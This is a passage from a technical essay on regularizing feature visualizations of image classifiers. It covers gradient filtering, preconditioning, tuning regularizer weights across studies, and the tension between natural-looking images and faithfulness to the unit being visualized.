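Blurring the image weakens everything in it at every step, including detail that the unit has responded to for hundreds of steps. One can blur the gradient instead:

x ← x + η K g

Here g is the gradient and K the blur. The filter acts on each change once, before the change enters the image.

Blurring the image and blurring the gradient give the same result for the first step from a blank image. With a blur of width 1, a wave that repeats every 2 pixels enters the image at 0.7% of its strength in the gradient. If the gradient stays constant, image blurring holds the wave near this level, whereas gradient blurring adds another 0.7% at every step. After 1,000 steps of gradient blurring, the wave is about 7 times as strong as a single unfiltered step would make it. For a wave that repeats every 16 pixels, the figure is 926. The ratio between the two waves stays at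 about 130 throughout the run, compared with 1,700 for image blurring. Gradient blurring therefore slows the growth of fine patterns but still lets them form if the gradient keeps the same direction.

*Feature Visualization* credits Øygard's 2015 post "Visualizing GoogLeNet Classes" with introducing gradient filtering, but this attribution is doubtful. The code in *deepdraw mixing classes* adds the unblurred gradient to the image and then blurs the image. *Peeking inside Convnets*, which uses nearly the same technique as the 2015 post, describes blurring between iterations as equivalent to a smoothness prior, which fits image blurring. However, the program may have existed in more than one version.

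Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook "DeepDreaming with TensorFlow" normalizes the gradient's frequencies with a Laplacian pyramid, which splits an image into bands of coarser and finer detail. To build one, the program blurs the gradient and subtracts the blurred version from the original, which leaves the finest band. It then shrinks the blurred version to half its size and repeats these steps for the next band. After a few rounds, it divides each band by the typical magnitude of its entries, enlarges the bands to full size and adds them together.

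Suppose the entries of four bands, from finest to coarsest, have typical sizes of 8, 4, 2 and 1. After normalization, all four are 1, so the coarsest band becomes eight times as strong relative to the finest. A fixed blur would remove the same share of fine detail for every unit, even one whose gradient contained little noise. *Feature Visualization* describes normalization as a kind of adaptive learning rate. But it also amplifies any band that contains little except noise, and like DeepDream's scaled steps, the normalized steps don't shrink as the search approaches a maximum.

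A Sobolev gradient arrives at a similar filter by redefining distance. The ordinary gradient gives the direction in which the response rises fastest if the length of a step d is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A Sobolev gradient uses a length that also depends on the differences between neighbouring entries. Along one row of pixels, the squared length is

Σ d_i² + μ Σ (d_i+1 − d_i)²

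A noisy step now counts as longer than a smooth one with the same sum of squares, so smooth steps increase the response more per unit of length. The steepest direction is the ordinary gradient with each wave of frequency ω divided by 1 + μ(2 − 2 cos ω). For μ = 1, this divides the wave that repeats every 2 pixels by 5 and the wave that repeats every 16 by 1.15. This strengthens the broad wave relative to the fine one by a factor of only 4.3, compared with 130 for a Gaussian blur of width 1, so sharp edges lose less. The added term is the quadratic form of total variation, applied to the change made in each step rather than to the image.

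Other definitions of distance can make noise worse. If a step's length is measured by the largest change to any pixel value, the steepest step changes every value by the same amount, up or down. *Feature Visualization* notes that this increases high frequencies.

### Preconditioner or regularizer?

In optimization, transforming the gradient in this way is called preconditioning. *Feature Visualization* argues that it changes which direction is steepest and how fast the search moves, but leaves the maxima where they are.

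We can see why by writing the image as x = Mz and optimizing z instead of the pixels. The gradient with respect to z is Mᵀg, so a step in z moves the image by ηMMᵀg. If MMᵀ = K, this is the blurred-gradient update. A Gaussian blur weakens spatial frequencies but removes none completely, so each image corresponds to exactly one z. Optimizing z therefore leaves the peaks of the response unchanged.

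Consider a response that depends on the strength b of one broad wave and the strength f of one fine wave:

a = −(b − 3)² − (f − 3)²

Its only maximum is at b = f = 3. The search starts at zero with a step size of 0.1. The filter leaves the broad wave unchanged and lets through only 1% of the fine one.

| | b after 20 steps | f after 20 steps | b after 2,000 steps | f after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
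| No filter | 2.97 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Filtered gradient | 2.97 | 0.12 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Filtered image | 2.97 | 0.006 | 3.00 | 0.006 |

Filtering the image changes the image that the optimization converges to, so it acts as a regularizer. Filtering the gradient only delays the appearance of high-frequency patterns, though the two methods would give almost the same result after 20 steps.

A real unit's response has many peaks, so the path of the search affects the result. If the gradient at the start is 3 in the direction of a broad pattern and 4 in the direction of a fine one, the unfiltered search moves mostly towards the fine pattern. The same filter changes the gradient to (3, 0.04), and the search may end at a different peak. The filter changes which starting images lead to each peak but does not move the peaks themselves.

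Coarse-to-fine optimization can also handle all the octaves together rather than in turn, by writing the image as a sum of small and large images, all enlarged to full size, and optimizing them at the same time. A coarse pixel that covers 8 × 8 final pixels receives the sum of their 64 gradient entries and passes its change on to all 64 pixels. If the entries are equal, those pixels change 64 times as much as they would through the full-size image alone. If the entries alternate in sign, they cancel and the coarse pixel doesn't change. The sum therefore works like a gradient filter that favours broad patterns, but any full-size image remains possible.

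The claim that gradient filtering leaves the maxima unchanged can also fail when pixel values are simply clipped to a fixed range. Take two neighbouring pixels limited to values between −1 and 1, and a unit with the response a = −x₁ + 3x₂. The best image is (−1, 1), with a response of 4. A blur that gives each pixel a weight of 0.6 and its neighbour 0.4 turns the gradient (−1, 3) into (0.6, 1.4). Both pixels then rise until they are clipped at (1, 1), where the response is only 2, and further steps do not change the image.

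L2 decay has a similar effect. If the program blurs the gradient g and then multiplies the image by 1 − θ, the image converges to ((1 − θ)/θ)ηKg, a blurred version of the unfiltered result. But if the L2 term is a penalty in the objective and the program blurs the gradient of the whole objective, the maximum does not move. The same blur, with the same kind of limit on pixel values, can therefore regularize in one program and not in another.

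Olah and colleagues extended preconditioning by optimizing the strengths of Fourier waves instead of pixels, with the frequencies scaled to have equal energy. They thought the images looked much better and developed faster, but found the methods hard to compare fairly because they need different settings.

They were also unsure whether the preconditioner only speeds up the search or acts as a regularizer too. The optimization kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not converged and they could not tell where it would end up. However, the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer switched off.

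Both observations are consistent with a search that stops before the fine patterns have time to grow. In that case, the limited number of steps acts as a penalty, and a longer run would bring the noise back. One could test this by continuing to optimize a finished image with the unfiltered gradient and small steps. If the noise returned, the filter had only delayed it, but if the image barely changed and the response stopped rising, the filter had led the search to a peak with little noise.

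## Choosing and combining the constraints

A program that limits pixel values, smooths the image and shifts it at random has to balance these constraints against each other and against the unit's response. Mahendran and Vedaldi combined them in one formula and left a single weight to tune. Yosinski and colleagues tried hundreds of random combinations of update operators and chose four of those combinations by looking at the resulting images.

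### The natural pre-image objective

Mahendran and Vedaldi use the term natural pre-image for a natural-looking image whose representation in the network has a chosen property. They search for one by minimizing

R_α(x) + R_TV(x) + C·ℓ(x)

R_α is the penalty on pixel values, including its hard ceiling, and R_TV is the smoothness penalty. The loss ℓ(x) is low when the image has the chosen property. Increasing C gives the loss more influence on the image relative to the regularizers. Jitter changes the loss to an average over shifted copies of the image.

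Only the loss depends on the task. For feature inversion, let Φ(x) be the activations that the image x produces in a layer and Φ₀ the activations that the original photograph produced. The loss is then

ℓ(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image that produces no activation at all. For activation maximization the loss is −a(x)/Z, where the constant Z adjusts for the unit's usual range of responses.

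The terms need a common scale because their raw sizes differ enormously. In a 227 × 227 image where every pixel deviates from the average by the typical 80 brightness levels, the sixth powers of these deviations add up to about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. Typical squared differences between neighbouring pixels add up to about 8 million, while the unit's response might be 30. Without a common scale, the weights would have to compensate for differences of about 15 orders of magnitude, and a different image size or exponent would require new weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore divide each term by its typical value, so that all three are around 1 for a reasonable image. They report that this simple step makes a very significant difference, and that without it they had to tune the settings carefully for each type of representation.

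With the terms on one scale, they could keep nearly everything fixed:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Weight of the loss, C | 1 |
| Exponent of the pixel-value penalty, α | 6 |
| Exponent of the smoothness penalty, β | 2 |
| Typical pixel length, B | 80 |
| Ceiling on pixel length | 2B = 160 |
| Typical difference between neighbours, V | B/6.5, about 12.3 |
| Number of steps | 300 |
| Initial step size | 0.01 × B²/α, about 10.7 |

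To set the initial step size, they calculated the step that would return a typical pixel to the average in one update if only the pixel-value penalty acted on it, and started with a hundredth of that. The optimizer then adapts the step for each pixel value, taking smaller steps where recent gradients have been large. They consider 300 steps a conservative number that suits every layer and task they tried.

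Mahendran and Vedaldi define the constant Z as Mρ², where M is the unit's highest response to the ImageNet validation photographs and ρ is the width of its receptive field in pixels. A unit that reaches M would have a loss of −1/ρ². For an AlexNet class unit, with ρ = 355, that is about −0.000008, which is much smaller in magnitude than the regularizers. Dividing by M alone would give −1, as the stated aim requires. In a reimplementation, printing the size of each term during a run is safer than copying the formula.

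### How the best C depends on the layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested C on feature inversion, where the original photograph's activations are the target. They inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 validation photographs at several values of C and measured the final loss, which they call the reconstruction error. With a large enough C, the error stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers. A small C made reconstructions from early layers much worse but had little or no effect on the error for deep layers.

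A simplified case helps explain the difference. Suppose a detail has strength 1 in the photograph and v in the reconstruction, and that the layer's activations change by k for each unit of its strength. If the regularizers cost v², the optimization minimizes

v² + C·k²(v − 1)²

which gives v = Ck²/(1 + Ck²). The detail then adds k²(1 − v)² to the reconstruction error. A layer that encodes the detail strongly might have k = 1, and one that mostly discards it k = 0.1:

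| C | Recovered, k = 1 | Error, k = 1 | Recovered, k = 0.1 | Error, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.002 | 17% | 0.007 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.003 |
| 300 | 99.7% | 0.00001 | 75% | 0.0006 |

At C = 1, the regularizers halve a detail that the first layer encodes well, and the error is large. They remove a weakly encoded detail almost completely, but the error is only 0.01 because removing that detail barely changes the layer's activations. Early layers retain most of a photograph's detail and deep layers discard much of it, so strong regularization raises the error mainly in early layers.

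They also checked whether the network assigned the reconstruction to the same class as the photograph. As with the error, early layers needed weak regularization, while deep layers tolerated much more. With a suitable C for each layer, the classes usually agreed in over 80% of cases. Reconstructions from deep layers kept their class even when they looked odd.

To rule out bad local optima as the cause of the differences, they repeated the inversion from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. The standard deviation of the error was about 0.02 or less at every value of C except 1. At C = 1, some starts ended noticeably further from the target than others, although in deep layers the reconstructions still mostly agreed in class.

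Another test compared reconstructions with photographs by measuring the overlap between their histograms of how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Weak regularization gave the best match for early layers and stronger regularization for intermediate ones. For the deepest layers, the value of C mattered little. This is a modest check on naturalness, because the smoothness penalty acts directly on the quantity that the histogram measures. An image could also match the histogram and still contain scattered pieces of objects.

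Mahendran and Vedaldi then asked 13 people unfamiliar with this research to compare reconstructions. They used 25 photographs, four AlexNet layers (the first pooling layer, the third convolutional layer, the last pooling layer and the class scores) and three regularization strengths (none, C = 100 and C = 1). Each participant saw two reconstructions of the same photograph from the same layer and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. Each participant's first five choices were practice and did not count.

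Participants preferred at least some regularization for all four layers, and they strongly preferred C = 1 for very deep layers. This is better evidence than the researchers' own impressions because the participants had no stake in the method. But the comparison covers only three regularization strengths, and participants judged how easily they understood an image, which doesn't measure its accuracy.

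For most of their inversions, Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on these values:

| C | AlexNet and VGG-M | VGG-VD-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Up to the third convolutional layer | Up to the end of the fourth block |
| 100 | Fourth convolutional layer | First layer of the fifth block |
| 20 | Fifth convolutional layer | Rest of the fifth block |
| 1 | All later layers | All later layers |

VGG-M resembles AlexNet but has smaller filters and strides in its early layers. VGG-VD-16 groups its 13 convolutional layers into five blocks. Getting readable images for the last convolutional layer and beyond meant accepting far stronger regularization than for the first layers.

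### Why these values don't carry over directly

For activation maximization, Mahendran and Vedaldi used C = 1 for every layer, including the first. They ran none of the tests above on this task. Two of those tests, the error and the histogram match, require an original photograph for comparison, and there is none in activation maximization.

C also works differently in activation maximization because the response can keep growing, whereas in feature inversion the target activations have a fixed size, which ties the image to a certain contrast. If the unit's response is proportional to the image's contrast, a smoothness penalty with β = 2 behaves like the L2 penalty described earlier. For a pattern u at contrast s, the objective is C·s·a(u) − s²·R(u). Its maximum over s is C²a(u)²/(4R(u)), so the same pattern is best at every C. For a linear unit that responds equally to waves repeating every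 16 and every 4 pixels, the broad wave ends up 13 times as strong as the fine one whether C is 1 or 100.

What changes this is the pixel-value penalty, because its exponent is 6 rather than 2. Measure contrast so that s = 1 is typical of photographs, and suppose that the scaled response is s, the smoothness penalty s² and the pixel-value penalty s⁶. The best contrast satisfies C = 2s + 6s⁵:

| C | Contrast s | Smoothness penalty | Pixel-value penalty |
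|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.74 | 3.0 | 28 |

At low C, smoothness determines the pattern and C affects only its contrast. Once the image reaches typical contrast, the pixel-value penalty becomes the main constraint. It penalizes fine and broad patterns equally, so raising C further adds fine detail. Even if raising C from 1 to 4 only makes the picture more vivid, higher values can still add noise.

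This calculation assumes a network without normalization layers, such as VGG-VD-16, and ignores biases. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that VGG-VD-16's colours were much more saturated than those of the other networks when they visualized convolutional layers, but "washed out" when they visualized classes. They attribute both results to the missing normalization layers. The calculation may explain how the same cause can produce both. If nothing in the network fixes the contrast, it depends on how strongly each unit responds compared with the penalties, so it can be high for some units and low for others.

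With the default settings, images from AlexNet were also a little blurrier than those from VGG-M, and images from VGG-VD-16 contained tiny blobs that probably excite its very small first filters. The same settings therefore don't impose an equally strong prior on every network. Part of the difference between two networks' images may come from how the fixed settings interact with each architecture.

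### Three hundred random combinations

Yosinski and colleagues used update operators, which have no common scale to normalize. Their program had five settings: the strength of L2 decay, the width of the blur, the number of steps between blurs, and the percentiles for the two operators that set pixels to zero. Each operator helped somewhat on its own, but combinations worked better in preliminary experiments.

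Testing every combination would have taken a lot of computation, since even four values for each of five settings give 1,024 combinations. Yosinski and colleagues instead tried 300 combinations chosen at random. A random sample of this size has a good chance of including one close to the best. If 1% of all combinations give excellent images, the probability that all 300 draws miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

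After looking at the resulting images, they kept four combinations that complemented each other:

| L2 decay | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Dimmest pixels set to zero | Least contributing pixels set to zero | Typical image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 | A sparse set of important regions |
| 0.3 | none | none | 20% | 0 | High-frequency patterns |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Lower-frequency patterns |
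| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% | Probably sparse outlines |

They describe the first three styles for the gorilla class. The entry for the fourth is inferred from its setting, which removes 90% of the pixels each time it is applied, and from their general remark that some combinations leave only sparse outlines.

No combination uses both of the clipping operators, which set pixels to zero, so none uses all four operators. The third combination, which they considered the best single choice, is also the simplest, because its decay is so weak that nearly all the regularization comes from the blur. The search therefore gives little evidence that adding the clipping operators to a blur helps if one wants only a single image.

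Yosinski and colleagues still recommend looking at all four, because each combination loses features that another preserves. For example, the blur of width 1 suppresses fur but preserves the outline of a head, while the combination without a blur preserves fur but tends to lose broad shapes. If a gorilla's face appears in all four, no single operator can be responsible for it. But the comparison can't rule out an influence that all four share, such as a bias towards images that people find recognizable, since the researchers chose the combinations that produced such images.

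This selection also relies on knowing what the unit represents. Yosinski and colleagues knew that they were looking at the gorilla unit, so they could tell which settings made a gorilla easier to see. For a unit in the middle of the network, nobody knows in advance what the image should show, and settings that bring out a familiar object may be the wrong ones. Yosinski and colleagues also chose the images for the other classes for interpretability, and those for hidden units to show the method's range. Their supplement gives a fairer impression of typical results because it shows one image for every channel of all five convolutional layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided this kind of selection by showing the first few channels of each layer, and found many of them hard to interpret clearly.

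### When one constraint makes another redundant

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues compared combinations of regularizers more directly. They used classes for which earlier papers had published images, to avoid picking classes that suited their own methods. They reimplemented Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, which they considered the best at the time, with total variation as a separate smoothing step at β = 1.

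Total variation alone gave better images than the methods that predate Mahendran and Vedaldi's, and adding jitter made no visible difference. The narrowing Gaussian blur did as well when combined with jitter, which they credit with making the images sharper. Because the blur and jitter were used together, those images don't show how much the jitter contributed.

In 2015, Wei, Zhou and colleagues had tried a different kind of prior in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, which pulls small patches of the image towards patches taken from photographs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this substantially improved the colours in feature inversion, but in activation maximization the images still lacked detail and repeated the same fragments, such as pieces of a lighthouse. All of these judgements are Nguyen and colleagues' own. They tell readers to look at the images and decide for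 themselves, but they did not publish the images from their extensive preliminary experiments on total variation.

By contrast, Mahendran and Vedaldi saw clear gains from jitter, as did Natekar and colleagues. Both results can hold if the smoothing differs in strength. Suppose a noise pattern becomes invisible below 10% of its original strength, and jitter alone reduces it to 20%. A strong smoothing step that leaves 5% already makes the noise invisible, so adding jitter to reach 1% makes no visible difference. A weaker smoothing penalty that leaves 40% makes the noise invisible only when jitter lowers it further, to 8%. Jitter would then appear useless in the first case and essential in the second, even though it reduces the noise fivefold in both.

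Because regularizers overlap in their effects, a test that adds one to a finished set measures only what it contributes beyond the others, not its value in general. The overlap also means that if jitter already removes much of the noise, one can reduce the smoothing and keep more of the texture that it would remove.

### Settings in recent studies

Recent work applies the same constraints to targets other than single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Researchers use it because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, and hope that each feature will respond to only one. In *SALVE*, the part of the autoencoder that computes the features is linear, so each feature is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant:

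a(x) = w·h(x) + b

where h(x) is the list of activations. Maximizing such a feature is mathematically the same as maximizing the layer's response along the direction w. A concept vector, a direction in a layer that a researcher has matched to a concept such as "striped", uses the same formula with a different w. The regularizers need no changes in either case, but their weights do. If w is twice as long, the response doubles, which has the same effect as halving every penalty. One should therefore scale each direction to the same length, or divide the response by its typical value as Mahendran and Vedaldi intended.

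*SALVE* starts from random noise and applies its method to an image classifier. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* works on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. It changes the latent image, a compressed version that the model decodes into pixels at the end, and compares single channels of one layer with sparse-autoencoder features of the same layer:

| Setting | *SALVE*, features | *Deep Dreams*, channels | *Deep Dreams*, features |
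|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on values | L2 penalty | Range penalty, weight 0.5 | Range penalty, weight 0.5; moment penalty, weight 0.5 |
| Total variation | Penalty with β = 1 | Weight 0.5 | None |
| Blurring the gradient | None | 0.5 | None |
| Filtering the gradient by frequency | None | Yes | Yes |
| Jitter | 8 pixels | 1 latent position | 1 latent position |
| Rotation | Random | 5° | 5° |
| Rescaling | Random | 1.1 | 1.1 |
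| Starting image | Random noise | Generated by the model | Generated by the model |

A small jitter in latent space is comparable to a larger jitter in pixel space. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, one latent position corresponds to 8 × 8 pixels of the decoded image, so shifting the latent by one position moves the image by about 8 pixels.

*SALVE* credits the penalties with keeping its images coherent and the transformations with preventing high-frequency artifacts, which are the usual reasons for using them. Its description of the method gives no numerical values for the penalty weights or the ranges of rotation and rescaling, and includes no comparison with any of the penalties or transformations removed. In its example, for a feature linked to golf balls, the image develops from noise through round shapes to the dimpled texture of a golf ball. This shows that the combination can work on such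 a feature, but not which parts of it are necessary.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* documents its choices in much more detail. The two limits on values suit the latent image, whose values mostly lie between −3 and 3. The range penalty is the average of the squared amounts by which values exceed these limits. The moment penalty is

|mean(z)| + |standard deviation(z) − 1|

for the latent image z, which keeps it close to the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the decoder expects. Values outside the usual range make the decoded picture oversaturated and overexposed.

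The study tuned one group of settings at a time, typically at four levels, and kept a change only if the images looked better. For seven settings, this takes 28 runs per unit, while testing all combinations of four levels would take 16,384. However, the result can depend on the order of tuning. If total variation is tuned before jitter is added, it has to suppress all the noise alone and ends up strong. Jitter then seems to add nothing, and the search never reaches the sharper combination of jitter with weak total variation.

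The starting image, made by amplifying the target feature while the model produced a picture, had the largest effect in the study. Starting from random noise instead produced fine noise for every channel and feature tested. This comparison was made before most of the regularizers were added, so the full set might work without the special starting image. Filtering the gradient by frequency gave clearer images for four of the six channels compared, made one look washed out, and made no difference for the other.

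Channels and sparse-autoencoder features needed different constraints. Mild total variation and a blurred gradient improved the channels, whereas the features were extremely sensitive to smoothing and benefited from the moment penalty. The study does not explain this sensitivity, but one possibility is that a feature stays at zero until its pattern is strong enough, so smoothing that weakens the pattern can reduce the gradient to zero.

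A light range penalty and mild transformations helped both features. For one feature, stronger transformations turned a muddy, crowd-like texture into cables, which also appear in the real pictures that activate it. So a regularizer can lead the search to a different, more informative maximum, as well as clean up the one it would have reached anyway. The match with real pictures is more convincing evidence of this than a cleaner look alone would be.

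The tuning relied on visual inspection of at most 30 channels and 30 features from one layer of one model. By contrast, the 2026 TRIBE v2 study of a face-selective brain region shows that researchers can quantify a constraint's effect when they know what the unit should respond to.

### A tuning order

The experiments suggest a sequence that avoids most of the interactions described above:

1. Divide the unit's response by its highest value on a set of photographs, so that one set of weights can serve several units.
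2. Choose the step size and the number of steps with only a limit on pixel values in place. The effective strength of decay and blurring depends on both, so changing them later would undo the rest of the tuning.
3. Add jitter of about a quarter of the layer's stride, and try larger shifts if regular stripes remain.
4. Add smoothing. Start strong enough to get broad shapes, then reduce it during the run or from one run to the next until noise begins to return.
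5. Add small rotations and rescaling, and set pixels to zero only if the background is distracting.
6. Go back to the smoothing and try a weaker setting, since the later constraints may have taken over part of its work.

It helps to tune on several units at different depths, including some whose function is unknown, and to keep two or three settings that give different kinds of image. Most settings leave a visible sign when they are wrong:

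| Setting | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pixel values | Colours saturate, and contrast keeps rising with more steps | The image stays faint, or no pattern forms |
| Total variation with β = 1 | Grain covers the image | Flat patches with sharp borders replace texture |
| Blur, or total variation with β = 2 | Grain covers the image | Edges soften and the image looks washed out |
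| Jitter | Fine stripes or checkerboards line up with the pixel grid | Patterns smear in units that depend on exact position |
| Rotation | Fine patterns at one exact angle fill large areas | Straight lines fan out towards their ends |
| Setting pixels to zero | Faint patterns fill the background | Parts of the object are missing |
| Number of steps | Shapes look faint or unfinished | Fine noise returns if only a gradient filter was holding it back |

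A faint image can result from strong decay, a low C or a small step size, and printing the size of each term will usually show which. The remedy for isolated bright spikes is a higher β in the total variation penalty, not a larger weight. For repeated copies of an object, the remedy is very strong smoothing at the start of the run, a bias towards the centre or a different starting image. Such copies don't mean that any of the settings above is too weak.

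## Natural appearance against faithfulness to the unit

Researchers usually tune regularizers until the images look good. But an image can look natural because it fits the prior and still leave out what excites the unit. Faithfulness is how accurately an image shows the features that drive the unit. A stronger prior can reduce faithfulness while making the image more convincing, and a viewer can't detect this from the finished image alone.

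### The 2017 ordering

*Feature Visualization* arranges the available methods by how strongly they constrain the image, from weakest to strongest:

| Approach | Condition on the image |
|---|---|
| No constraint | It only has to excite the unit |
| Frequency penalties | It may contain little fine detail |
| Transformation robustness | It must excite the unit after small shifts, rotations and rescalings |
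| Learned priors | It must resemble images that a second network has learned to model |
| Dataset examples | It must be an actual photograph |

Olah and colleagues claim that strong regularization gives realistic images but risks misleading correlations, while weak regularization avoids those correlations but has less connection to how people use the network.

A small calculation shows where these correlations come from. Suppose a unit responds to birds and ignores branches, so its weights are w = (1, 0). Suppose also that the strengths of the two patterns have a variance of 1 in photographs and a correlation of 0.8. A Gaussian prior with these statistics has the covariance matrix Σ, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The image that maximizes w·x − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x is

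x = Σw = (1, 0.8)

The branch appears at 80% of the bird's strength although the unit doesn't respond to it. A prior that treats the two patterns as independent would give (1, 0), with no branch. Smoothness penalties only relate pixels to their neighbours, so they can spread a dot into a blob but can't add a branch the way a generator trained on photographs can. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the warning that with learned priors, it is hard to tell the generator's contribution from the network's.

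The ordering ranks families of methods at typical settings, and strong regularization doesn't always produce a realistic image. With a large enough weight, total variation reduces any image to a single colour. The prior then determines nearly everything about the image, but the image doesn't look like a photograph.

### A unit with two patterns

Smoothness penalties can't add objects, but they can change the balance between patterns that the unit does detect. Take a linear unit that responds to a coarse wave of strength c at frequency ω = π/8 and a fine wave of strength f at ω = π:

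a = c + 3f

The same increase in strength raises the response three times as much for the fine wave. Under a penalty proportional to ω², the objective is

c + 3f − λ((π/8)²c² + π²f²)

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

c = 64/(2λπ²) and f = 3/(2λπ²)

The best image therefore shows the coarse wave about 21 times (64/3) as strongly as the fine one. A plain L2 penalty changes only the image's overall scale, so it keeps the unit's coarse-to-fine ratio of 1 to 3.

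The smooth image is easy to read, but a viewer would wrongly conclude from it that the unit detects broad shading, perhaps with a trace of texture. At equal contrast, the smooth image produces a response of 1.14 and the L2 image 3.16, so the smooth image reaches only 36% of the possible response. The β = 2 penalty on neighbouring pixels is milder than ω² at the finest frequency, but it still favours the coarse wave by a factor of about 9.

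### The case for natural images

One argument for the smooth image is that people use these networks on photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that classifiers are essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them.

The two-pattern unit supports this argument better than one might expect. In photographs, the variance of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so the coarse wave has about 64 times the variance of the fine one. If the variances are 64 and 1 and the waves vary independently, the variance of the response is

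1² × 64 + 3² × 1 = 73

The coarse wave accounts for 64 of the 73, or 88%. On photographs, the unit does behave mostly like a detector of broad shading.

Across photographs, the covariance between a wave's strength and the unit's response is 64 for the coarse wave and 3 for the fine one. The two waves appear in the smooth image in the same ratio, 21 to 1. This match follows from x = Σw, because an ω² penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with the same variances as the waves have in photographs. The smooth image therefore shows which patterns accompany a high response in photographs. Someone who wants to know how an attacker could manipulate the unit needs the L2 image, which shows which changes raise the response most.

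But the argument depends on the weights. If the fine wave's weight is 30 instead of 3, the variance of the response on photographs is 64 + 900 = 964, and the fine wave accounts for 93% of it. The smooth image still shows the coarse wave about twice as strongly, at 64 to 30. So even a prior that matches photographs perfectly can hide the main cause of the response, because the image shows each pattern's strength but not its weight.

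### Fine patterns that the network uses

There is evidence that trained classifiers do depend on patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature non-robust if it helps to predict the label but a tiny, deliberate change to the image can reverse it. They tested whether such features are enough to train a classifier:

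1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target class at random, for example "cat".
2. Change the photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier labels it a cat.
3. Store the changed photograph with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look random to a person. Yet a network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the test images on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Networks trained on the original data reached 95.3% and 96.6%.

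The random labels might have carried a little information about the visible content, so a stricter version chose the target class based on the original class. For example, every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would then misclassify the test photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%, far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that priors used to make explanations readable hide features that are meaningful and predictive for the network.

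This is strong evidence that such features exist in the data, and it undermines the assumption that everything a prior removes is irrelevant to photographs. It doesn't establish how much of the noise in activation maximization consists of them, because the experiment used whole classifiers and small changes to photographs, while activation maximization usually starts from noise and targets one unit. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all.

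*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a smoothness penalty may remove details of the object it is meant to make visible.

One can test whether a unit uses fine detail in ordinary images by removing the finest frequencies from photographs that excite it. If the response drops, the unit uses that detail, and a smooth visualization leaves out something relevant. For the two-pattern unit, removing these frequencies would reduce the response's variance by 12% with a fine weight of 3 and by 93% with a fine weight of 30.

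Another check is to test the noise pattern on a second network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on one of their relabelled sets, and the architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. A noise pattern that excites the same class unit in an independently trained network is therefore more likely to reflect the data than a blind spot. The second network should have different strides, since two networks with the same sampling grid may produce the same artifacts.

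### Three measures of faithfulness

People use "faithful" for several properties, and an image can have one without the others.

An optimized image's activation can be compared with the unit's highest response to a set of photographs, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used for scaling. If the best photograph produces a response of 30 and the optimized image only 12, the photograph contains something the image lacks, or the image has too little contrast. A response above 30 shows that the optimization worked, but a viewer may still not see why the unit responds so strongly. Images optimized without constraints look like noise but score highest on this measure, and the turtle that a classifier labels a rifle would also score well for the rifle unit.

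If an image shows a bird on a branch, one can test whether the unit responds to the branch by erasing it and measuring the response again. In the earlier example with w = (1, 0), erasing the branch does not change the response, while erasing the bird reduces it to zero, so the branch came from the prior.

Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. To follow up, they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still described a bird. The synthesized images came from a learned generator, so in this case a strong prior did not add the expected bird, and the visualization correctly indicated that the branch was sufficient for the network to describe a bird.

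Erasing an object from an image may create edges that affect a unit's response. If the unit takes the maximum over several positions, erasing one of two dog heads has no effect, even though either alone would excite it. Erasing an object also removes any fine pattern on its surface, so a lower response doesn't prove that the visible shape mattered. Blurring the object instead helps to separate the effect of its shape from that of the pattern.

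A faithful image should help someone predict how the unit will respond to new images. Testing those predictions can reveal what the image omits, whereas removing parts of the image can only test what it shows. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A single clear cat face could produce a high response and pass the removal test, but nobody would predict from it that the unit responds to cars. The cars appeared after Olah and colleagues optimized several images together and rewarded differences between them, though this reward can also introduce unrelated details such as eyes.

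The two-pattern unit with a fine weight of 3 shows how far the measures can diverge. For prediction, assume that a viewer expects a response in proportion to the overlap between the new image and the visualization:

| | L2 image | Smooth image |
|---|---|---|
| Response at equal contrast, compared with the maximum | 100% | 36% |
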